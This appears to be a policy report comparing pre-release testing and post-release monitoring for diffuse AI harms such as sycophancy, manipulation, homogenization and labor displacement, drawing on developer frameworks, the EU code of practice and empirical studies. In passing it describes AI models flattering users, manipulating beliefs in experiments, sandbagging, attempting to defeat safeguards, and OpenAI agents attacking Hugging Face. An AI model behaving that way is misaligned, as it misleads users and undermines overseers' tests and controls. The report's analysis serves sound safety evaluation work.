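# Which diffuse AI harms to test for before release and which to monitor afterwards

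## Diffuse harms, propensity tests and monitoring defined

A diffuse harm from artificial intelligence (AI) accumulates from many small effects across people or over time, and blocking any single step would not prevent it. Examples are manipulation, chatbot flattery that distorts people's judgment, the growing similarity of people's opinions and writing, and job losses from automation. A pre-release test is any measurement made before a model reaches the general public, from automated question sets to experiments with paid participants. Post-release monitoring is the collection of evidence on use and effects once the public has the model, whether by the developer, outside researchers or the state. Testing time is limited, so developers and regulators have to choose which diffuse harms to check before a release and which can wait for evidence from use.

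### The contrast with a bioweapon

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no content rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would pass it. Across many sessions, though, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. The paper presents this as a scenario worth investigating and does not claim that any particular product behaves this way.

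In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction between two kinds of catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple civilization. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, while an accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger brings collapse. Lost savings and lost jobs count as diffuse harms even if they never lead to collapse.

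By contrast, a person who wants a model's help to build a biological weapon has to complete a chain of steps, at least one of them very hard. If the model cannot help with the hard step, its help with the easy ones matters much less. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a procedure for designing tests. The designer starts from the decision that the test will inform, describes the threat in detail, identifies the capabilities that are critical bottlenecks for an attacker, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. Their worked example is an insider's cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to biology.

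The level set in that last step is a capability threshold, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define as a model capability, set in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. They concede that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared. However, capability is easier to measure than risk.

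Flattery gives a capability threshold very little to work with. Gekker and colleagues require that crossing a threshold should make the threat more likely, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Any current chatbot can write glowing praise on request, so a threshold on that capability would flag every model and distinguish none of them. Models differ in how often they praise when nobody asked them to, and there more is not simply worse. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in two formulas. The usual statistical model of test results gives the probability of success on a task as

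$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More capability always helps, so a single cut-off makes sense. For a tendency they multiply two such curves (leaving aside an adjustment for narrow bands):

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

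Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is certain in the middle of the band, about 50% likely at either limit, and unlikely far outside. One of their examples offers a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with a 50% chance and \$500 with a 1% chance. The \$30 option has the highest expected value, \$15, but a reckless system chooses the \$500 option and a timid one chooses the certain \$10.

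A chatbot can probably also agree with users too little as well as too much, since running down sound plans is a fault too. This extends the paper's findings by analogy. The paper names sycophancy as a tendency of this sort, but its experiments cover color preference, risk aversion, introversion and making pronouncements about things one does not know. A developer could still set a maximum for flattery, but it would also need a minimum and a statement of the conditions under which both limits hold.

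Widespread use also means that a rare harm can affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. If one in 10,000 of them (an invented figure) made a harmful decision in a given week because of undeserved praise, that would be 50,000 people. A laboratory study with 1,000 participants would most likely include no such case.

The two classes of harm overlap somewhat. Koessler and colleagues note that developers' early threshold policies listed persuasion alongside biological and cyber capabilities.

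### Four things a study can measure

A man tells a chatbot that he wants to put \$40,000 of savings into a fourth café on a street that barely supports three, and the chatbot says the plan is brilliant. Researchers could study this exchange by measuring capability, propensity, efficacy or population outcome.

**Capability** is what a model can do when pushed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". To measure capability here, a tester would instruct the model to write the most convincing praise it can. The tester should also ask the model to list the plan's weaknesses. If the model cannot find them, its praise is an error of judgment, but if it finds them and praises the plan anyway, that is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with,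 flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

**Propensity** is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes it as what a system tends to do. For example, a tester could submit several hundred bad business plans without specifying a tone and count how many the model praises. The rate may change if the user adds that he has already quit his job, or if the chatbot has stored his earlier enthusiasm in its memory. Memory settings and system instructions can change what the same model does, so Li and colleagues want providers to report which configuration they tested.

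**Efficacy** is how far a model's behavior changes what people believe or do, so measuring it requires human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model for at least five turns or, in the control group, read information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and were asked to make commitments, including a financial one. A version for the café example would compare people who heard praise with people who read cards, and measure how much of a small sum each would put in. Researchers cannot ethically let participants lose their savings, so an experiment like this measures a proxy for the harm. Efficacy also has to be measured separately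 from how often a model behaves manipulatively, because the researchers found that this frequency did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds.

**Population outcome** is the change across a whole population, in this case more failed cafés and more lost savings than there would have been without the chatbot. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it. Rents and interest rates change at the same time, and people already set on opening a café may be the ones who seek encouragement. Li and colleagues discuss Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of chatbot use, which had this problem. The trial randomly assigned chatbot versions and conversation types, and these made no significant difference to the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Because the trial did not randomize the amount of use, this correlation does not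 establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. Users may discount praise from a chatbot that praises everything, so it would have a high propensity to flatter but low efficacy. A model that seldom flatters can still do a lot of damage if enough people use it.

### The stages of a release

A developer gathers this evidence in a rough order. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days because it had made the model too flattering.

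| Stage | Who uses the model | Evidence that first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Nobody; programs submit prompts and score replies | Capability scores and propensity rates on fixed prompts |
| Expert testing | Staff and invited specialists | Judgments of tone; faults for which nobody had written a test |
| Opt-in trial | Volunteers | Feedback from people with tasks of their own |
| A/B test | A random share of users, while the rest keep the old version | Differences between versions in ratings and patterns of use |
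| Full release | The general public | Rare failures, and effects on groups too small to show up earlier |
| Later surveillance | The general public, over months or years | Slow changes in people, and population outcomes |

Not every release goes through every stage. OpenAI described the opt-in trial only as a plan for some cases. A developer can run experiments with paid participants at any point before release, and they are then the earliest evidence of efficacy.

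An A/B test involves real users, but it counts here as a pre-release test because it happens before the general public has the new version. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but only for whatever the developer chose to record. In the café case, that would be whether users gave the praise a thumbs-up, and the man with the \$40,000 might well have done so. OpenAI launched its flattering update after the A/B results and automated tests looked good, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off.

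A pre-release test is launch-blocking if a bad result stops or delays the release. Developers can also run tests without using the results to decide whether to launch. At the time of that update, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

### Model, interaction and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three levels: the AI system, people's interaction with it, and its effect on wider systems such as the economy. For misinformation, an evaluator might ask whether the model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in shared media declines. The paper calls the first level "capability" but includes in it how often a model makes errors or reproduces stereotypes, so this level covers both capability and propensity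 as those terms are used above. Efficacy belongs to the level of interaction, and population outcome to the level of wider systems.

Weidinger and colleagues place labor-market effects and growing sameness in knowledge and creative work at the level of society. They add that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become noticeable only at that level.

In the paper, the levels from model to society have no chronological order, and evaluations at all of them can run at once. For example, an economist can forecast job losses before a release, and a tester can measure a propensity long after one. But forecasts and comparisons with earlier technologies give only initial indications, and a system's direct effects may remain unknown until people use it.

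Research has concentrated on the model. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most looked at outputs in isolation. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and output. The shares overlap because one measure can cover several components. Both reviews cover work up to about the end of 2023, so the balance may have shifted since.

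Rismani and colleagues also borrow a distinction from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property, a hazard is an attribute outside its safe bounds, and a harm is what people suffer as a result. For example, the share of bad plans that a chatbot praises is an attribute, too high a share is a hazard, and the lost \$40,000 is a harm. A propensity test can find the hazard but cannot measure the harm.

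### The simple proposal

One way to divide the work is to test before release for harms that appear in the model's behavior, such as sycophancy and manipulation. Monitoring after release would then cover harms that appear only in society, such as labor displacement and homogenization (a loss of variety in what a population writes or thinks).

The closest published scheme is by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They separate impacts that an evaluator can assess in a base system with no particular application, such as bias or privacy, from those that require a social context, such as labor and creativity. They say that the categories overlap, and they link every technical category to at least one social one. They sort impacts only by where to evaluate them, and this report adds the division into before and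 after release.

There are good reasons to support the proposal. A test on fixed prompts can be repeated and used to compare two versions of a model, and if the result is bad, the developer can change the behavior through training. Akbulut and colleagues make model behavior the main target before release because evaluators can measure it reliably in advance. They add that an attempt at manipulation can wrong a person even when it fails. Developers cannot measure job losses from a model that nobody has used yet. Supporters of the proposal can still take social harms seriously and agree with Li and colleagues, who warn against inferring that a harm is insignificant because it is hard to see.

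Leaving aside current rules and objections to any fixed division, whether the division works depends on four criteria. The first, and the only one the proposal uses, is whether the harm arises in a single model's behavior or only once many people use the same few models. The second is whether a test predicts the harm. The proposal assumes it does, but a laboratory result is a poor reason to delay a release if it predicts little about what happens outside the laboratory. The third is whether monitoring would detect the harm early enough to matter, which the proposal also assumes. The fourth is who could act on the finding. A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters, but if several companies sell models that can do the same office work, one company's decision to hold back its own may save very few jobs.

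## How developers and regulators divide these harms today

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union have each listed the risks a developer should assess before releasing its most capable models. The lists mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. None includes sycophancy, homogenization or labor displacement. Some include manipulation, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether to test for it before release.

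### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI measures some capabilities at every release that the policy covers, and calls them Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

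- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat scenario reaches the level of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
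- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI's tests in three areas can currently block a model's release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). If a model reaches the threshold that OpenAI calls High in any of these areas, the company will not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

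OpenAI has not publicly applied the criteria to the four diffuse harms. The table applies the wording of the criteria to each harm, and several of the verdicts are open to dispute.

| Criterion | Sycophancy | Manipulation | Homogenization | Labor displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Partly: bad decisions add up, but the route to mass harm is indirect | Yes: a large influence campaign | Doubtful: no established route to mass deaths or losses | Yes: employers replace workers and incomes fall |
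| Measurable | No, as worded: it is a propensity, and the criterion requires capability tests | Partly: experiments can measure efficacy | No: it depends on how many people use the same models | Partly: tests cover office tasks but not employers' decisions |
| Severe | Only as a sum over many users | Possibly, for example in an election | Unclear | Yes, if lost wages count as economic damage |
| Net new | Mostly: no earlier flatterer talked privately with hundreds of millions of people | Partly: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversation is new | Doubtful: mass media and search engines may have similar effects | Mostly: older software could not do much of this work |
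| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no: the developer can withdraw the version | Disputed: corrections can change beliefs but not an election result | Not instantaneous; nobody knows whether lost variety would return | No, if retraining and income support work |

Of OpenAI's five criteria, sycophancy most clearly fails measurability, because that criterion is about capabilities and sycophancy is a propensity. OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Two of its entries, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards, do include propensity in their definitions. Both could make OpenAI's other tests or safeguards unreliable, which sycophancy does not obviously do.

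Whether sycophancy is severe depends on how the losses are counted. If undeserved praise led 50,000 people a week to lose \$40,000 each on failed cafés, the losses would be \$2 billion a week and would pass \$200 billion in a little under two years. That total could count under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which has no time limit and does not require a single event. The criterion that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable is harder to meet, because OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a flattering model long before then.

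No diffuse harm is instantaneous, so each can meet that last criterion only if it is irremediable. If labor displacement cost five million workers \$40,000 each in annual wages, they would lose \$200 billion a year, although some of that money would go to employers and customers. Someone applying the criterion would include this harm only if they expected retraining and income support to fail.

A risk is not ruled out just because it develops gradually. OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from its older category of model autonomy partly because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities might be impossible to undo. A similar argument could apply to a labor market that changes faster than governments can respond, though OpenAI has not made it.

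Homogenization fits the criteria least well, because a capability test cannot track the potential for severe harm unless someone has described how that harm would happen. Manipulation is the most borderline case, since no criterion clearly excludes it and OpenAI used to track it.

The policy also limits which releases get tested. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 probably would not have qualified on that ground, because the problem was the chatbot's manner rather than its capabilities. OpenAI later decided to let sycophancy block a launch, but under a separate process.

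### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta from December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*, each category had four risk levels, and OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. A "high" score for persuasion could therefore have stopped a release.

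On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle these risks through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, but not persuasion.

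OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. It believes that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it cited its work on standards and state legislation for tracing where digital content comes from. It also said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion, without naming the criterion they fail. That criterion is probably severity, because OpenAI's sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, but the company did not explain why a manipulated election or a large propaganda campaign would not be severe enough.

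*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, collected reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to downgrade persuasion when language models are becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems seem to be getting closer to posing it.

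One AI safety researcher, who was not affiliated with OpenAI and spoke anonymously, defended the change, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment and is less well defined and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn cite a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasive power alone would give the same high score to a model that talks people out of a false belief and one that talks them into it.

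Radsch's objection is to the severity threshold. Serious harm to a child can fall far short of thousands of deaths, so OpenAI could accept her point and still exclude persuasion under its own criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, makes an argument that is harder to answer within the framework. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response, but he points out that the first version's Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would surely be able to cause severe harm, and OpenAI now has no persuasion threshold that would catch it. He also put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models. Its answer called the reasoning coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. The o3 answer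 adds little to the argument, but putting persuasion among the Research Categories would have been a reasonable middle course. OpenAI created that list for areas where it cannot yet measure a threat rigorously, and the anonymous researcher's main point was that persuasion is difficult to measure.

### Manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI addressed manipulation again a year later in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is undated, but OpenAI (2026) announced its publication on 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

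The newer document covers four risks: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines the last as risks from the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. For the first three risks, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory because the field is so new.

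OpenAI states that many manipulation risks "are best addressed" through system-level measures, such as post-deployment monitoring, rather than model evaluations before deployment, but later softens this to "may be best addressed". The argument has some merit for influence operations, the example given with the firmer claim. An influence operation may involve hundreds of accounts that each request a few harmless-looking posts. A tester who studies the model's replies one at a time would see nothing unusual, while an investigator with access to usage records might notice that the accounts are working together.

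The argument for monitoring is weaker for a chatbot that pressures its own user. The conversation involves no coordinated accounts, and the user may not realize anything is wrong. Testers can look for this behavior before release with simulated users or paid participants. OpenAI's definition focuses on campaigns, so its preference for monitoring may be reasonable for those but may leave this kind of manipulation untested.

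The Frontier Governance Framework also defines severe harm differently. Its definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than \$1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident condition tends to exclude diffuse harms. The invented café losses come to \$2 billion in a week, twice the threshold, but they are spread across 50,000 separate incidents. Because the definition uses the word "including", OpenAI could in principle count other severe harms.

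### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety policy. That policy uses Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, describes these as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

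Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns misuse. It applies to models whose manipulative capabilities are powerful enough that someone could use them to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high-stakes contexts (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) added the condition that this use result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) keeps manipulation as one of three misuse risks, alongside CBRN and cyber.

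A company representative told Axios that the new suite of evaluations includes studies with human participants. The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues came out of this research, and in them some models had explicit instructions to manipulate while others did not. A threshold for misuse has to be based on how effectively a model manipulates when a user asks it to, because a model that seldom manipulates anyone unprompted might still be very effective on request.

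The definition leaves a lot to judgment. "Substantially" could mean ten points or thirty on a 100-point scale of belief, and the developer must decide which contexts count as high-stakes. Gekker and colleagues say experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would be difficult here. Google DeepMind (2026) itself calls the manipulation level exploratory.

OpenAI uses the same word for its own approach, so the two companies agree that the science is immature, but DeepMind runs imperfect tests and expects to improve them, while OpenAI relies on monitoring until better tests exist, and perhaps afterwards too. They may disagree partly because they have different harms in mind, and partly because they hold different views on whether laboratory results predict anything outside the laboratory. DeepMind's practice shows that a developer can measure manipulation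 before a release. Its framework is otherwise no broader than OpenAI's, and it has no level for sycophancy, homogenization or labor displacement.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk more broadly than OpenAI's criteria do. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from a model's advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition includes reach, a harm that is small for each person but affects millions can qualify more easily.

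The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for models of this class: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The chapter emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so it covers more than the coordinated campaigns in OpenAI's definition.

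For each risk, the signatory's analysis has five elements, which may overlap and repeat:

1. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from research literature, incident data and expert interviews.
2. It evaluates the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) or effects, with methods that are at least state of the art.
3. It models how the risk could lead to harm.
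4. It estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
5. It monitors the model after release, for example through user feedback and reports of incidents.

Under the code, signatories therefore test for manipulation before release and monitor it afterwards, as they do for CBRN and cyber risks. The code also allows tests of a model's propensities, whereas OpenAI's measurability criterion covers only capabilities.

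OpenAI's approach to manipulation is hard to reconcile with this. The company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the code, but it prefers monitoring to model evaluations for many manipulation risks. The code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The framework's section on tiers has a heading for manipulation but lists no tiers under it. However, OpenAI's preference for monitoring applies to "many" manipulation risks, not all, and the company expects its approach to change. The European AI Office, which supervises these duties, would have to decide whether that is enough to comply with the code.

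The four named risks do not include harm to labor markets or to diversity of opinion. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples to consider include risks to economic security, freedom of expression and information, democratic processes and public mental health. A developer could place mass unemployment under economic security, and sycophancy that feeds delusions under mental health. Homogenization fits less well, because people can remain free to express opinions that have grown alike. In each case the developer first judges whether the risk is systemic, so the code protects people much less against these harms than against manipulation.

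The code also treats speed and reversibility differently from OpenAI. It lists high velocity and difficulty of reversal, along with reach and a tendency to compound, among the characteristics that help make a risk systemic. A slow harm that spreads widely and compounds could therefore qualify without being instantaneous or irremediable.

The drafts differed over which risks developers had to assess. The first, from November 2024, listed six: the four that survived, plus large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. It did not include labor displacement or homogenization. In April 2025 Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament feared the latest draft had made testing for the spread of disinformation and the undermining of democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. The final text requires developers to assess harmful manipulation and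 names the undermining of democratic processes as one of its possible effects, which answers part of that concern. Disinformation that does not amount to manipulation, such as a model's errors about a voting deadline, is still left to the developer's judgment.

### Changes in the second half of 2026

OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework, for reasons unrelated to diffuse harms. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after its AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company promised a broader framework that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The post does not mention persuasion, sycophancy or employment.

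Some of the new measures extend monitoring to the period before release. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity covered. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. These can all happen while a model is still inside the company, but diffuse harms arise only once the public is using it, so this monitoring would not detect them.

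The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version of the Preparedness Framework. The company did publish an updated Model Spec on 29 October, which is relevant to manipulation because it is one of the places OpenAI moved its rules on persuasion to in 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview dated 18 November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors their behavior during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment.

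It is less clear whether Google changed its framework in this period. A July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, of 17 April, as the latest. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported stricter security for three kinds of capability and new "tracked" tiers below the company's critical thresholds for CBRN and misalignment. Version 3.1 already contains a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, so Rijo may have been describing the April text. Google was using the tiers by October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model's CBRN capabilities against both a critical and a tracked level. A lower tier gives a developer a warning before a model becomes dangerous enough to need the full set of protections. A similar tier for manipulation, which Rijo does not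 mention, could be useful while the tests are still exploratory.

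## Where the harm arises: opinions and ideas growing alike

Under the first criterion, a harm belongs in pre-release testing if it lies in a model's behavior, and in post-release monitoring if it arises only because many people use similar models. Homogenization involves both. Suppose a thousand people in different towns ask a chatbot what business to open with \$40,000, and it tells 600 of them to open a café. Each reply may be sensible on its own, but a tester could find the pattern before release by asking the same question a thousand times. Monitoring after release is needed to learn how many people ask and how many of them then sign a lease.

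Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes an opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots are already standardizing how people speak, write and think. So far, there is much better evidence that chatbots' answers are alike than that people are becoming more alike.

### Variety in the models' answers

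In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two answers with nearly the same content get a similarity score near 1, and unrelated answers get a score near 0. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so someone who asks a second company's chatbot for another opinion may well get a very similar one.

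These scores look striking because answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format even when their ideas differ. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, they scored pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median pair scored 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers still converge, but less than the first comparison suggested. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated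 pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. This is a serious gap, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does the same may only be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but they suspected language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

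Two other studies from 2026 compare models with people. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers, which can be matched exactly without embeddings. In the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of people's first answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The comparison is rough because the human data came from US undergraduates in about 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. Countries were an exception to the pattern. 66% of the students named the United States, while the models, which have no home country, spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

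Parikh also gives each model a score for how unusual its answers are. An answer $a$ scores

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of matching answers from all the other models, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. A model's score is the average over its answers, in bits, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as likely to come from the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Two DeepSeek versions built on the same base model scored 1.61 and 3.23, a gap that Parikh attributes to their later training. A developer could therefore run the 96 prompts on each candidate release and see whether it had become more conventional than its predecessor. The score does depend on the other models, so it can change when a competitor releases something new. Over three months in 2026,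 however, the models' pooled answers moved no more than repeated sampling would move them.

One-word answers reveal little about advice or argument. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by five models. It counted a main argument as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same argument in that debate. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors probably look for people who disagree, so a random sample of readers might have been less varied. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

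The result also depends on the prompt. When Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set of essays, each model recovered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five together recovered 73.9%. Together, the models recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt reliably increased variety as measured by embeddings, but did not significantly increase the number of separate ideas. The report of a pre-release test would therefore have to list the prompts and system instructions used. The test would also need questions with many good answers, because variety is undesirable when a question has one right answer, such as the dose of a medicine.

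### Changes in the people who use them

Repetitive models matter only if people adopt what they read. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several earlier experiments suggesting that writers do. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different authors became less diverse when the authors wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found the same for brainstorming, although each participant felt more productive. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could see ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike.

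Doshi and Hauser's result shows why we must distinguish a per-user effect from a population effect. The per-user effect is the change in one person's writing or views after using the model, which in this study was an improvement. The population effect is the change in variety across everyone, which a study can detect only by comparing people with one another. A developer that asked each writer whether the model had helped would have received positive answers, but they would not have revealed the change in variety.

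The evidence on opinions is less consistent. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions, even when the chatbots aren't trying to persuade. But in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a motion with a standard chatbot changed their opinions by 0.122 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position moved much more, toward the user's side.

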